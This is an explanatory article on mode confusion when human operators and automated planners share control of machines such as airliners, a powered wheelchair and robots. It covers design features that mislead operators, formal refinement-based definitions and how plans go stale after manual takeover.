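# Mode confusion when human operators and automated planners share control of a machine

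## Modes, planners and supervisory control

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a person believes a machine is in and the mode it is actually in. Psychologists and engineers have studied it since the early 1990s, mostly in aircraft cockpits, where the US Federal Aviation Administration considers it a significant safety concern. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) surveyed the research in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* and found hardly any case studies from outside aviation. But the problem can also arise in a car, a ship, a drone, a powered wheelchair or a robot for servicing space shuttle tiles.

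A machine under shared control can take commands from a human operator, who steers or supervises it, and from software. The software often includes a planner, which chooses a route or a sequence of actions and passes it on for execution. If either the operator or the software can also transfer control, the operator must also keep track of who is in control.

### One button, two effects

A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it responds to a given input. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) describes a simple example, a cordless phone that rings while it sits in its cradle. Lifting the handset answers the call, but the owner then presses the receiver button out of habit, meaning to start the conversation, and cuts the caller off. The phone has two modes. When it is idle, the button opens the line, and during a call the same button ends it.

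Pressing the button was a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. The owner's false belief about the mode was mode confusion. It began when the handset left the cradle, before the owner pressed anything, and would have done no harm if the owner had started talking instead. The dead line was an automation surprise, which is any behaviour of the automation that its operator did not expect. Mode confusion is only one cause of such surprises. A phone that drops a call because its battery has run down can surprise an owner who is right about the mode.

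Mode confusion can begin well before the operator is surprised by the machine's behavior. Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate this with a toy machine that takes input *a* or *b* and produces output *x*, *y* or *z* each time. The machine has four modes, but the user's mental model has only three. If the user enters *a* four times, the machine produces *x, y, z, x*, as the user expects. If the user enters *a, b, a, a*, the user expects *x, y, z, x* again but gets *x, y, z, z*. The *b* put the machine into the mode the user does not know about, but the outputs matched the user's expectations until the fourth input. An operator who relies on being surprised will therefore discover some mismatches late, and anyone who wants to explain a surprise has to examine what happened before it.

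Published work does not always keep these terms apart. In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) note that mode confusion is sometimes called automation surprise, a more general term. They also apply "mode confusion" to a crew that does not fully understand what the automation does in a certain mode. Under the narrow definition, such a crew misunderstands the machine but may still know which mode is active. Bredereke and Lankenau use the term only for surprises that matter to safety. Two studies that count "mode confusions" may therefore be counting different things.

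Engineers disagree about whether "mode" means anything that "state" does not. Chambers (2026), in *The States and Modes debate*, an exchange on a system safety mailing list, argued that what industry calls a mode is structurally identical to a state, and wanted to abolish the word. Peter Ladkin replied that nobody can discuss autopilots without it. The wheelchair that Bredereke and Lankenau studied suggests a way to settle this. Commands to turn its wheels by 30 and 35 degrees put the chair in different states, but Bredereke and Lankenau assign both to one mode because they are equivalent for avoiding obstacles. A mode in their sense is still a state, but one that leaves out every difference irrelevant to safety. The word is worth keeping because the operator has far fewer modes than states to keep in mind.

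### The control loop and its models

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors the machine while automation controls it from moment to moment. For example, a groundskeeper might use a robot to paint white lines on sports pitches. The groundskeeper enters the type of pitch on a handheld panel and presses start. The planner works out the order of the lines and sends a path to the controller, the software that turns commands from the planner or the human operator into commands to motors and other actuators. The wheels turn, the paint valve opens, and sensors measure the robot's position and speed. The controller compares these measurements with the path and corrects the steering. The panel displays some of this activity to the groundskeeper, who can pause the job or take over with a joystick.

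None of the parties has direct access to the robot's true condition, so each works from a model of it. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, start from the rule that anyone or anything controlling a complex system needs a model of how the system behaves in general and what state it is in now. In software this is the process model, a controller's or planner's record of the state of the machine and its surroundings. The painting robot's controller might record its position, its speed and whether the valve is closed. The planner needs to record which lines are finished.

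The human operator's mental model is what she believes about how the machine works and what state it is in. Rodriguez and colleagues divide it into a model of the process, here the robot on its pitch, and a model of the automation, which she needs because she usually acts on the process only through the automation. The groundskeeper may know exactly where the robot is and still not know what it will do when she releases the joystick.

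Feedback updates all these models, but at very different rates. The painting robot's controller might read its sensors many times a second, while the planner might receive an update from the controller only at the end of each line. The groundskeeper's model changes when she looks at the robot or the panel, and the panel shows only what its designer put there. Rodriguez and colleagues describe two ways a model can fail to match the facts. It can be wrong or incomplete from the start, as when the groundskeeper never learned that the robot resumes painting by itself after a pause. Or it can start out correct and become outdated because feedback about a change was wrong, late or absent. Where several people and programs control one machine, their models must also agree with one another. The diagram by Rodriguez and colleagues has a single automated controller, so a separate planner adds another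 model that can conflict with the others.

An operator's mental model of the automation can be incomplete, as long as the operator knows about the gaps. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the model as necessarily a simplification, and add that even the designers often do not completely understand what the automation can do. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, a person who knows that a machine may react at any moment within certain limits is not surprised by exactly when it does.

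Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models, which lead operators to take inappropriate control actions. The computer scientist John Rushby, whom Bredereke and Lankenau quote, thought that most of the automation surprises in the literature came from designs so poor that no plausible mental model could have represented them accurately. These claims are compatible, because an inaccurate mental model may be the immediate cause of a wrong command while the design explains why any reasonable person would have held that model.

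An airliner has the same loop under other names. The flight management system holds the programmed route and serves as the planner. A flight guidance system compares the aircraft's measured position, speed and altitude with the desired values and generates pitch and roll commands to reduce the difference. The crew operates it mainly through a panel of switches, and a display in front of each pilot shows the active modes. In the system that Joshi and colleagues analysed, the crew can select a mode by hand, but a subsystem such as the flight management system can also request one automatically. Some modes can be "armed" first, which means they become active only when the aircraft meets a criterion, possibly a minute after the pilot requested them.

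### Three kinds of mode

When an operator and a planner share control of a machine, its "mode" can mean several things. The supervisory mode determines whose commands the controller currently obeys. The control mode is what the controller is doing, such as initializing, moving or holding the machine stopped. The controlled equipment also has an operating state. For example, a gripper may be open or closed, and a pump may be running or idle.

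Suppose the painting robot halts halfway along a touchline, and the groundskeeper takes the joystick to drive it back to the shed. The panel reads MANUAL. The spray head is in its painting state, in which the valve opens whenever the wheels turn. Because the robot is stationary, she sees no paint coming out and assumes that the head is off.

| Kind of mode | Actual | What the groundskeeper believes |
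|---|---|---|
| Supervisory mode | Controller obeys the joystick | Controller obeys the joystick |
| Control mode | Holding the robot stopped | Holding the robot stopped |
| Operating state of the spray head | Painting | Off |

The operator pushes the joystick forward, and the robot draws a white line across the pitch to the shed. The same push would have been right with the marking head off. The label on the panel was also correct, but it described something she had not misunderstood.

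A false belief in one of the other rows would have caused a different problem. If the planner had still been in command, the controller might have ignored her joystick and then driven the machine along the touchline while she walked in front of it. If the controller had still been initializing, it might have discarded her first push, and she might have pushed again, harder. A designer has to show the operator all three facts to prevent all of these mistakes.

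Operators do not necessarily sort modes this way. Bredereke and Lankenau wrote down one experienced driver's mental model of Rolland, a powered wheelchair with added sensors and a computer that can steer it around obstacles. The model had four modes: halt, user control, avoid and steer back. This list mixes who is driving ("user control") with what the chair is doing ("halt"), which works well enough until both matter at once.

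### From text editors to cockpits

The idea of mode error is older than this kind of automation. The psychologist Donald Norman included it in a classification of human slips in 1981, and early research dealt mostly with simple computerized devices such as word processors. For example, a typist hits the Insert key without noticing, and the next words overwrite existing text. Norman later gave mock advice to designers who wanted more errors, telling them to "change the rules" from one mode to the next.

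In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) questioned his classification. In an ordinary slip, a person means to do one thing and does another. The typist's action matches the intention, but the typist has misjudged the situation, which determines what the keystroke does. They concluded that a mode error is part slip and part misjudgement. They also insisted that it requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes. That makes "human error" a poor name for it, since the typist could not have made this error on a machine without modes.

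The user of a word processor works at his own pace. The mode changes only when he gives a command, and nothing can go wrong until he acts. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that the classic concept of mode error, which grew up around such devices, no longer covered "glass cockpits", the airliner flight decks built around computer screens. The first automated systems had few modes, with one setting for each function, so a designer could put the mode indication in one fixed place. A pilot who chose the wrong mode usually found out quickly. On the newer flight decks, a pilot who wanted to change altitude had at least five ways to do it, and the mode indications were spread over several displays.

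More significantly, the automation had begun to change mode by itself. It might do so when the aircraft reached an altitude that the crew had programmed much earlier, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. Rodriguez and colleagues use the term "indirect mode change" for a change that the automation makes without an explicit command from the operator. Such changes also complicate the pilot's own commands, because the same button may activate different modes depending on the state of the system when the pilot presses it.

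Operators can then no longer tell the mode just by remembering their last command. They now need what Sarter and Woods called "mode awareness", the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. The human factors researcher Earl Wiener used to say that pilots on automated flight decks most often ask what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question, which gave the journal version of their paper its title, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995).

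Woods and colleagues explain how the fourth question arises. To predict the active mode, an operator has to combine the displays with outside events, earlier instructions to the system and anything a colleague may have entered. Operators who do this find the automation predictable, but missing a single item can be enough to cause an automation surprise, in which the machine seems to act on its own.

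Automation that acts for long stretches also makes errors of omission possible. With a word processor, mode errors were errors of commission, in which the user did something wrong. A flight management system can control an aircraft from shortly after takeoff through landing, so a wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time, and the crew's error may be failing to step in.

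## Why shared control produces mode confusion

Theories of mode confusion usually start with a mental model that does not match the machine, either because it was wrong from the outset or because it has become outdated. Shared control makes it harder to keep these models up to date. If an operator, a planner and a controller can each change something that the other two need to know about, changes must be reported along six routes, and adding a fourth party raises the number to twelve.

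The problem can arise even between two people. Nancy Leveson's system safety textbook *Engineering a Safer World* describes an airliner that lost contact with air traffic control for a long time after a change of shift. The outgoing controller did not mention the flight in his briefing, so his replacement assumed it had already left their radio frequency. When she gave the crew an instruction and heard no reply, she took the silence as confirmation. The next sector was supposed to call her if the aircraft failed to check in there, and when no call came, she took that as confirmation too. Controllers had once marked a paper strip when an aircraft checked in, but the electronic strips that replaced it had no standard way to show this. The replacement controller typed a symbol into a comment field, while her colleague usually relied on memory or ticked a box.

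Automation can make an operator's outdated mental model of the machine harder to correct. Pilots of conventional aircraft learn to scan a fixed set of instruments repeatedly. Some pilots of the Airbus A320, a highly automated airliner, report that they no longer do this and instead look where they expect the automation to change something. They may not check a value for a long time if they expect it to stay the same. A pilot who is wrong about the mode is then unlikely to look at the display that would show the error.

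### Six features of a confusing design

Stale and faulty models can occur with any machine, so the theory gives a designer little idea of what to change. In 1997 Leveson and colleagues listed six design features that can lead to mode confusion: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. Joshi and colleagues write that the list is based on the premise that some design patterns are more likely than others to cause mode confusion, and that the evidence for this premise came from Sarter and Woods's studies.

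An interface is ambiguous when the same entry or message can mean different things in different modes. *Engineering a Safer World* describes an operating-room device with a warmup mode and a normal mode. The device starts in warmup and returns to it whenever someone adjusts either of two settings. The controls have different effects and the alarm messages have different meanings in the two modes, but nothing on the device shows which mode is active. Four alarm conditions share two messages, so staff who see an alarm have to work out the mode before they can tell what has gone wrong.

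Inconsistent behaviour means that similar tasks call for different actions, or that the same action has different results for reasons the operator may not know about. On the A320, one protective function was available in every configuration of the automation except altitude acquisition, the mode that activates as the aircraft nears its target altitude. Pilots who had found the protection in every other configuration had reason to expect it there too. Deterministic software can still be inconsistent in this sense, because its response may depend on an internal state that the operator can't see.

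Some indirect mode changes happen without any action from the operator. Others happen when the operator enters data, such as a new target altitude, that changes the mode only under certain conditions, or when the operator selects one mode and gets another. On the A320, for example, selecting a lower altitude normally does not start a descent until the pilot pulls a knob. But if the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target, the selection alone activates "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle.

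A display can fail to show a mode change even when the operator made it. In a launch control system that NASA was designing, an operator could temporarily turn off the alarms, and nothing on the display showed that they were off. Anyone who took over at a shift change would have assumed from the silence that nothing was wrong. People are bad at noticing when a signal is absent. At one nuclear power plant, engineers replaced an analog alarm display with a digital one that did the same job. The old display's screens went blank when it failed, but the new one's froze, and the operators did not immediately realise that they had lost their alarms.

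A machine limits the operator's authority when it ignores or overrides a command. A video recorder might ignore every button except stop and power while it is recording. In the powered wheelchair that Bredereke and Lankenau studied, a safety module between the joystick and the motor stops the chair if it is dangerously close to an obstacle, whatever the driver does with the joystick. A driver who doesn't know about this limit may think the chair is broken or switched off. *Engineering a Safer World* warns against safeguards that keep the operator from intervening in an emergency the designers did not foresee.

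An unintended side effect is an extra result that the operator did not expect. In a simulator study, Sarter and Woods found that experienced A320 pilots did not know that entering a runway change after the approach data would delete all the altitude and speed constraints they had already entered, even though those constraints might still apply. Pilots are very busy at this stage of a flight and often program the approach as soon as they know the runway, so they would need to know this when the runway changes late.

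The six features overlap. The operating-room device has an ambiguous interface, but it also changes mode indirectly and gives no feedback when it does. The list doesn't rank the features or include estimates of how often each one leads to an error. Some of the features are hard to remove from a machine under shared control. If a planner can take over or change course by itself, indirect mode changes will happen. If software can stop the operator from hitting something, the operator's authority is limited. A designer can remove most ambiguity and many side effects, but the other features often come with functions the customer wanted.

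### A descent that stops by itself

Rodriguez, Leveson and colleagues looked for these features in a flight management system's control of an airliner's descent. They used the pilot's guide for the MD-11 as an example. Because they did not know the real design or the reasons for it, they made up much of the information and warned readers not to apply their results to the actual aircraft.

In their design, the system keeps the descending aircraft on a programmed path. If the speed rises more than five knots above the target, the message "ADD DRAG" appears on the navigation display, and the pilot has to apply the speed brakes by hand. A speed limit also applies below a certain altitude. If the aircraft is still exceeding that limit when it is 750 feet above that altitude, the system displays a message about the speed limit, makes that altitude its new target and levels the aircraft. The mode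 changes from "descent path" to "descent path overspeed". Once the speed has fallen to three knots below the limit, the system clears the message and resumes the descent.

Suppose the limit is 250 knots below 10,000 feet. If the aircraft is flying faster than that at 10,750 feet, the system levels it off, then resumes the descent once it has slowed to 247 knots. The pilot commands neither change, and the flight mode annunciator, which displays the active modes, stays the same throughout. The only sign of the new mode is a message that appears on a different screen and later disappears. A pilot would presumably notice from the altimeter that the aircraft had levelled off, but might not know why, or that it would soon start down again.

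Rodriguez and colleagues also found inconsistent behaviour. If the speed falls more than five knots below the target, the display shows "REDUCE DRAG". This looks like the counterpart of "ADD DRAG", but it requires no action, so pilots who have learned to respond to "ADD DRAG" must learn not to respond to this message. If the speed falls more than ten knots below the target, the system adds thrust by itself.

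Some of the problems came from the documentation. The pilot's guide and the system specification gave different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent. In a master's thesis with the same title as the group's paper, Mario Rodriguez (2000) reported that the specification of the overspeed mode did not mention any display. The conditions for the "ADD DRAG" message were in another part of the document, and nothing linked the two, so an engineer who read the definition of the mode could not have known whether the pilot would find out about it.

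Rodriguez and colleagues suggested alerting the pilot when the descent stops and when it resumes. The mode change would still be indirect, but the pilot would be more likely to know about it. They left it to human factors experts to decide which of the features they had found were real problems. The study shows that an analyst can find such features on paper, but because no pilot flew the design, it doesn't show how many pilots they would confuse.

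Mode problems can also be divided by what the operator gets wrong. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) traces them to three factors: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding what the machine does in that mode, and not being able to predict the consequences of the next mode transition. In the descent described above, one pilot may think the aircraft is still in the ordinary descent mode. Another may know that the overspeed mode is active but not that it stops the descent. A third may know both and still be surprised when the descent resumes.

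Mode confusion, in the narrow sense, means misidentifying the current mode. Failing to predict a transition easily leads to it, because after the transition the pilot's belief about the mode is out of date until some feedback corrects it. Degani and colleagues also point out that each component of a complex system has its own modes, so the status of the whole system is a list of all the active ones. Four components with three modes each can combine in up to 81 ways.

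### When does a model disagree with a machine?

All these accounts rely on a mismatch between the operator's mental model and the machine, but none defines exactly what counts as a mismatch. Bredereke and Lankenau tried to define it. They describe the machine only by events observable from outside, such as a push on a joystick or the start of a movement. They describe the operator's mental model in the same way, as if it were a second machine running in parallel in the operator's mind. They then check whether the real machine behaves only in ways the mental model allows.

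To answer it, they use a standard comparison from computer science called failures refinement. A trace is a sequence of events that can occur. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the machine may refuse afterwards. If $P$ is the machine and $S$ is the mental model, the machine refines the model when

$$\text{traces}(P) \subseteq \text{traces}(S) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{failures}(P) \subseteq \text{failures}(S).$$

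In other words, the machine never does anything that the model rules out and never refuses to do anything that the model guarantees.

Suppose a caller has just dialled a number and expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone. A phone that always gives the busy tone passes the test, because the caller knew that this could happen. If the phone itself starts to ring, it fails, because the caller's model contains no such trace. A phone that stays silent also fails, but comparing traces would not reveal this, because the model also contains the trace that ends after dialling. The silent phone fails because it refuses both tones, while the model allows it to refuse only one.

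Operators can compare their expectations only with what they perceive, and they may miss a signal that is too quiet or an obstacle that is out of sight. Bredereke and Lankenau therefore apply a function, SENSE, to the machine's behaviour to turn events in the world into events in the operator's mind. They apply a corresponding function to the mental model to account for what operators believe about their own senses. For example, a person who knows that the phone is hard to hear in a noisy room is less surprised to miss a call. An automation surprise occurs when the perceived behaviour does not refine the expected behaviour.

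Finally, they reduce both descriptions to what matters for safety. For the wheelchair, they replaced speed commands between −42 and 84 centimetres per second with three values: standstill, slow and fast. A mode is then everything the machine may still do or refuse from a given point on, as far as safety is concerned. Mode confusion occurs when

$$\text{SENSE}^{M}_{\text{SAFE}}(\text{REQ}^{M}_{\text{SAFE}}) \not\sqsubseteq_F \text{SENSE}_{\text{SAFE}}(\text{REQ}_{\text{SAFE}}).$$

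Here REQ is the required behaviour of the machine and its surroundings, and the superscript $M$ marks the operator's version of it. The crossed-out symbol means that the right side is not a failures refinement of the left.

The test runs in only one direction, whereas most other researchers who compared a model with a machine by computer required the two to be equivalent. Bredereke and Lankenau suspect this is because few tools can check anything weaker. An operator who knows that a planner might take either of two routes, but not which, has a faulty model under equivalence but an acceptable one under refinement. Refinement gives the more sensible result, since nobody can foresee every choice a planner makes. But a model with many open possibilities is hard to keep in mind, so Bredereke and Lankenau recommend that designers avoid hidden internal choices or add a signal that shows which choice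 the software has made.

The definition also led them to classify mode confusions by cause, with one class for each place where the comparison can break down:

- The operator has incorrect knowledge of the machine or its surroundings.
- The operator leaves out something relevant to safety when simplifying that knowledge for the task at hand.
- The operator fails to perceive an event, or perceives it without registering it.
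- The operator has a correct model but makes a mistake in using it, for example by forgetting the current mode.

These causes are all in the operator, but they correspond fairly well to the design problems on Leveson's list. Missing feedback leads to failures of perception, and unintended side effects lead to incorrect knowledge. Inconsistent behaviour makes a correct model harder to learn and use. Knowing the cause also helps a designer choose a better remedy, since more training will not help an operator who cannot see the relevant event.

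### The wheelchair Rolland

Bredereke and Lankenau tried out their definition on Rolland, a wheelchair developed at the University of Bremen for disabled and elderly people. It detects obstacles with a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder. The driver steers with a joystick. When an obstacle is ahead, the software works out the path the joystick position implies. If this path passes to the left of the obstacle, the chair steers around it on the left. If the driver heads straight for the obstacle, the software assumes the driver wants to approach it and does not change the steering.

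The chair switches to obstacle avoidance without a command from the driver, and the designers expected this to cause trouble. A driver who hadn't noticed the change would keep holding the joystick forward after the detour, and the chair would go off in the wrong direction. They therefore programmed the chair to return to its original heading if the joystick had not moved.

The analysis used Lankenau's own four-mode mental model of the chair. He had driven it a great deal and could write the model directly in the formal language. The chair had no requirements document, so the researchers reconstructed its requirements from the source code. They wrote down the mental model first so that a fresh look at the code would not influence it.

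Bredereke and Lankenau found one problem before running any automatic check. When the wheelchair turns, its back swings out and may come close to an object behind the driver's head. The software detects the object and changes the chair's motion, but the driver sees no reason for the change. They proposed a light to show when the software is steering around something.

An automatic search then found two problems they had not known about. The first arose because a driver feels the joystick at once but may take longer to feel the chair accelerate. Meanwhile, the driver can give another command while the chair still seems not to have responded to the previous one. They did not consider this serious at the chair's top speed of about 6 kilometres per hour. The second was a mistake in Lankenau's model. He believed the wheels always pointed straight ahead when the chair was standing still, but the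 driver can turn them without moving the chair. This affects safety because a driver may need to turn the wheels fully before setting off to get past a nearby obstacle. A driver who thinks this is impossible will start with the wheels straight and take a wider curve.

Bredereke and Lankenau corrected these problems in their models by changing the description of what the driver knows and perceives, and left the chair as it was. The search then found no more problems. This result applies to one expert driver, and only for as long as he remembers what he learned. Even he, having helped to build the chair, had a false belief about how it behaves when it stands still, and a new user would probably have more false beliefs.

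### Two sources of commands

In all these cases, the operator lacked knowledge or missed something. Shared control can also cause trouble when the operator and the planner both have correct information. Suppose the groundskeeper steers the line-painting robot left to avoid a sprinkler while the planner sends it right to finish a line. She knows where the robot is and what the planner is doing, and the planner's record of the robot's position is correct. The controller still receives two conflicting commands and can carry out only one.

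The designer needs a rule for such conflicts. The operator might always have priority, the latest command might take effect, or the software might override the operator only to prevent a collision. But the operator then also has to know the rule. If the groundskeeper thinks the joystick always has priority but the robot obeys the latest command, she may let go too soon.

The supervisory mode is meant to prevent conflicts by putting one party in charge at a time. This works only if all parties have the same information about who is in charge. If the groundskeeper believes she is in charge and the planner's process model records that the planner is, both will send commands. If she believes the planner is in charge and its process model records that she is, neither will send commands, and the robot will be in the same position as the airliner that lost contact at the change of shift. Rodriguez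 argues in his thesis that analysts could in theory use a model of the supervisory modes to find where such errors are possible.

Mistaken beliefs and conflicting commands also make each other worse. Bredereke and Lankenau say that mode confusion often causes the conflicts between Rolland's driver and its software. The reverse can also happen, because settling a conflict may require an extra mode. When Rolland returns to its original heading after a detour, holding the joystick forward means "go back to the way we were going before" instead of "go straight ahead". This removes a source of mode confusion for drivers who never noticed the detour, but it may create a smaller one. A driver who noticed the detour and likes the new direction may hold the joystick forward to keep going that way and find the chair turning.

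Their formal definition does not treat conflict between the operator and the software as mode confusion in itself. If the operator expects the software to override a command, the machine's behaviour matches the model and passes the check, however often the operator and the software work against each other. The definition also covers only one operator and one automated system, and treats everyone else as part of the surroundings. Leveson's approach is a better fit for a machine with a separate planner because it allows for several human and automated controllers, each with its own model.

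### Does the term explain anything?

One could object that "mode confusion" is only a new label for what happened. It means that the crew believed the machine was doing one thing while it was doing another, which describes the error but doesn't explain why the crew held that belief. The term can also lead to circular reasoning, in which an investigator infers the false belief from the wrong action and then uses the belief to explain the action.

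Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson made a related criticism. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, they doubted that avoiding mode confusion would by itself reduce crashes from automation surprises. They saw the underlying problem as a "knowledge gap". Operators tend to notice whatever confirms the mode they think the machine is in, so they lose track of the actual mode. This description fits the air traffic controller who took each silence as confirmation and the A320 pilots who look only where they expect a change.

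The best reply to the charge of circularity is that a formal definition makes the claim testable. Before anything goes wrong, an analyst can obtain the operator's mental model from a manual or an interview, compare it with the machine and derive a specific sequence of events that should surprise the operator. The evidence for the operator's belief then no longer comes from the error. Byrnes and Sturton take a similar approach to four kinds of design flaw, including limits on operator authority and indirect mode changes. For each kind, they write a single property to check against the specification before anyone has designed an interface.

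The reply works for the design side of the problem, but the original objection still partly applies to Bredereke and Lankenau's definition. They distinguish modes only by what the machine may do next. Any surprise that matters to safety therefore counts as mode confusion, because a machine that behaves differently than the operator expected must by definition have been in a different mode. If a dead phone battery mattered to safety, an owner who didn't know about it would have mode confusion too. Saying that mode confusion caused a dangerous surprise therefore doesn't explain the surprise. The explanation has to come from the particular mismatch that the analysis finds, such as Lankenau's belief about the wheels.

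Their answer to Hourizi and Johnson has a similar limit. They say their definition covers biased perception, because the SENSE function can lose different events in different modes. But they admit that such a function would be hard to describe precisely enough to use, and they advise designers to fix perception problems before running the formal check. The definition allows for the psychological cause but doesn't identify it. Hourizi and Johnson are therefore right that a theory of mode confusion also needs an account of attention.

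The design theory has some support from real errors. Leveson and Everett Palmer, a NASA researcher, analysed a mistake that pilots had often described in incident reports, and traced it to a flaw in the software requirements. They needed both a formal model of the software and a simple model of how it looked to the pilot to identify the problem, as one would expect if the cause was a mismatch between the two. But they already knew which error they were looking for. Predicting a new one would be a harder test, and neither Rodriguez and colleagues nor Bredereke and Lankenau checked whether other operators made the errors their models predicted.

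## What changes when the automation makes its own plans

A simple autopilot holds a heading or an altitude that the pilot has set. A pilot who knows the active mode and the setting can predict most of what the autopilot will do. A planner chooses future actions itself, so an operator can predict much less from the mode. The operator also needs to know the current plan, which step the machine has reached, and which events will make the planner replan.

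An operator who knows which mode the automation is in can still misunderstand its plan. In the 1995 accident near Cali, Colombia, for example, the flight computer was steering an airliner towards a beacon the crew had selected by mistake.

### The step as well as the mode

Frank's *An Intelligent Agent for Autonomous Lunar Exploration* describes a simulated spacecraft that moves across the Moon by hopping on its landing engine. A planner works out whether the craft has enough fuel and power for a hop, and a separate program, the executive, carries out the plan. The main engine and the craft's attitude (the direction it points) have separate controllers, each with its own modes.

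The hop includes one engine burn to gain height, another to send the craft towards its target and a third to stop its forward motion. All three use the same modes, with the engine on and the attitude controller following a commanded attitude. A display that showed only modes would therefore look the same at the start of the journey and near its end. The craft also uses one pair of modes both to descend at 10 metres per second and to cover the last few metres at 1 metre per second.

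The executive changes state only when certain conditions are true. It requests a plan only after it has checked the craft's systems and has a position, and it starts the hop only once it has a plan. Frank's simulation has no operator who takes over, but an observer who did not know these conditions could not tell why the craft was standing still. If the cameras find no safe place to land, the craft may have to fly back to where it took off, which an observer could easily mistake for a fault.

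### One interruption, step by step

A person who takes over from a planner can also leave the planner with a false picture. Suppose the line-painting robot is halfway through a football pitch:

1. The planner has sent the controller a path along the halfway line. Its process model records that the touchlines are finished, that the halfway line is not, and that the ground beyond it is clear.
2. The groundskeeper takes the joystick to steer around a puddle. The supervisory mode changes to manual, and the planner keeps its plan.
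3. She paints the rest of the halfway line herself. Meanwhile, a colleague wheels a portable goal onto the pitch.
4. She presses "resume", and the supervisory mode changes back to automatic.
5. The planner sends the rest of the old path. The robot drives back to the point where she interrupted it, paints a second line a few centimetres from hers, and heads for the next line straight through the goal.

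In the last step, the panel correctly reads AUTO, and the groundskeeper's belief and the planner's record both match it. But the plan is stale because it depends on a state of the pitch that has since changed. The robot's sensors will have corrected its position, but the position does not indicate whether the grass is already painted.

Here the planner's process model is wrong because it lacks something the groundskeeper did. Her own model may be outdated too. If she expects the robot to continue from where she left it, she will be surprised when it drives back.

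In traded control, a person and a robot take turns. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, describe a basic problem with this arrangement, which is that the robot has no information about the state of the world or the task when the person finishes. In an extreme case, the person forgets to secure a fastener that the robot's next step relies on. Kortenkamp and colleagues expect smaller side effects, such as a tool left at a slightly different angle, to be more common.

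Each side may also lack knowledge that the other has. *Robot-Proxy Grounding*, a thesis on exploration robots, points out that users need a complex mental model of the robot to write detailed plans, but the data the robot returns may not be enough to build one. The robot also cannot ensure that its response to an unexpected event fits what the users wanted from the plan.

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais treat the operator and the automation as two agents of the same kind. They model each agent's possible actions in a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place when the conditions for a transition are met. A conflict shows up as a deadlock, a state in which no further transition can occur. Their method can find a conflict without assuming that the human caused it.

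### Taking turns with a robot arm

Kortenkamp and colleagues built their system around 3T, a robot control architecture with three tiers. The planning tier produces a list of tasks for the robot and the person. The sequencing tier breaks each task into actions, such as moving the arm or closing the gripper, and tries different ways of achieving them. The control tier runs the small programs that read the sensors and drive the joints.

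They demonstrated it with an arm that maintains a mock experiment bay like one a space station might have. Only a person can remove the bay's protective blanket. The arm then takes off a cover, exchanges a battery, tightens two bolts and lifts crystals in front of a camera so that a human expert can decide which to replace. The planner includes the person's tasks in the plan, and the software uses a colour camera to detect when the person has removed the blanket.

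The user can also take over when the plan doesn't call for it. When she selects "manual", the sequencing tier brings the current action to a safe stop and the control tier switches to programs for remote control. The software still keeps the arm within its joint limits. When she selects "autonomous" again, the sequencing tier checks the world for significant changes before it continues.

An earlier version scanned the whole work area periodically, which could be slow and resource-intensive. When the robot needs an object, the later version looks for it if its recorded location is old or an action has failed. When the gripper closes on the battery, the software also compares the gap between the jaws with the width of the handle. If they differ, it reports an error and tries again.

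These checks would catch many stale plans, but only where the designer has provided a sensor and a test. In the pitch example, a check for obstacles would detect the goal but not the finished line. Likewise, a camera might show that a fastener is in the right place but not that it is loose.

The operator follows the plan on a checklist that shows whether each action is pending, under way, successful or failed, and who is responsible for it. The checklist also displays the values the software predicted beside the ones it measured. Unlike a mode display, it shows which step the robot has reached. But an entry stops updating once its action is complete. If the operator later undoes that action by hand, the checklist will still show it as successful, so her record of the plan can become outdated as well. Kortenkamp and colleagues did not test the checklist with users.

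### Approving the plan first

The 3T user also sees the plan before anything moves. She can change who does a task or when it starts, ask the planner for a new version, and press "Go" when she is satisfied. The planner follows her preferences where it can but keeps to fixed safety rules.

*Human-Supervised Semi-Autonomous Mobile Manipulators for Safely and Efficiently Executing Machine Tending Tasks* (Al-Hussaini, Thakar and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm on a mobile base that loads and unloads factory machines. The operator interacts with the planner mainly by approving its plans. The planner turns a description of the task into movements and shows her a simulation. She can then authorise the plan, give the planner more information, or drive the robot herself where the model of the workspace is too uncertain. In preliminary trials, non-experts quickly learned to use the system.

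Approval gives the operator a chance to learn the plan while there is still time to change it. Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008), in *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, found some evidence that this kind of exchange helps. When software gave users feedback on their own plans before the robot carried them out, the users performed better on an exploration task and had more accurate mental models of the robot's capabilities. However, an operator who understands a robot's capabilities may still not know which step of the plan it has reached.

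A simulation is also only as accurate as its model. If the model omits a machine's open door, the simulated arm will pass through the space where the door is, and the operator may approve a plan that would cause a collision. Her approval covers only one version of the plan, so if the planner later replaces it without a new approval step, she will be supervising a plan she has never seen.

### When should the planner ask again?

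A planner that asked for approval of every small correction would be exhausting to supervise, so the designer has to choose which events should involve the operator again. Shaikh and Goodrich (2018), in *When does a Human Replan?*, propose four triggers for a robot crossing a map with moving enemies. The user tells the robot how to travel by mixing three colours representing "quickly", "stealthily" and "efficiently".

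In the simplest case, the robot offers a new route at regular intervals. It can also offer one when the properties of the current route change. For example, an enemy may move close to a route that was well hidden when the user chose it, so the route no longer matches her intent even though its shape is the same.

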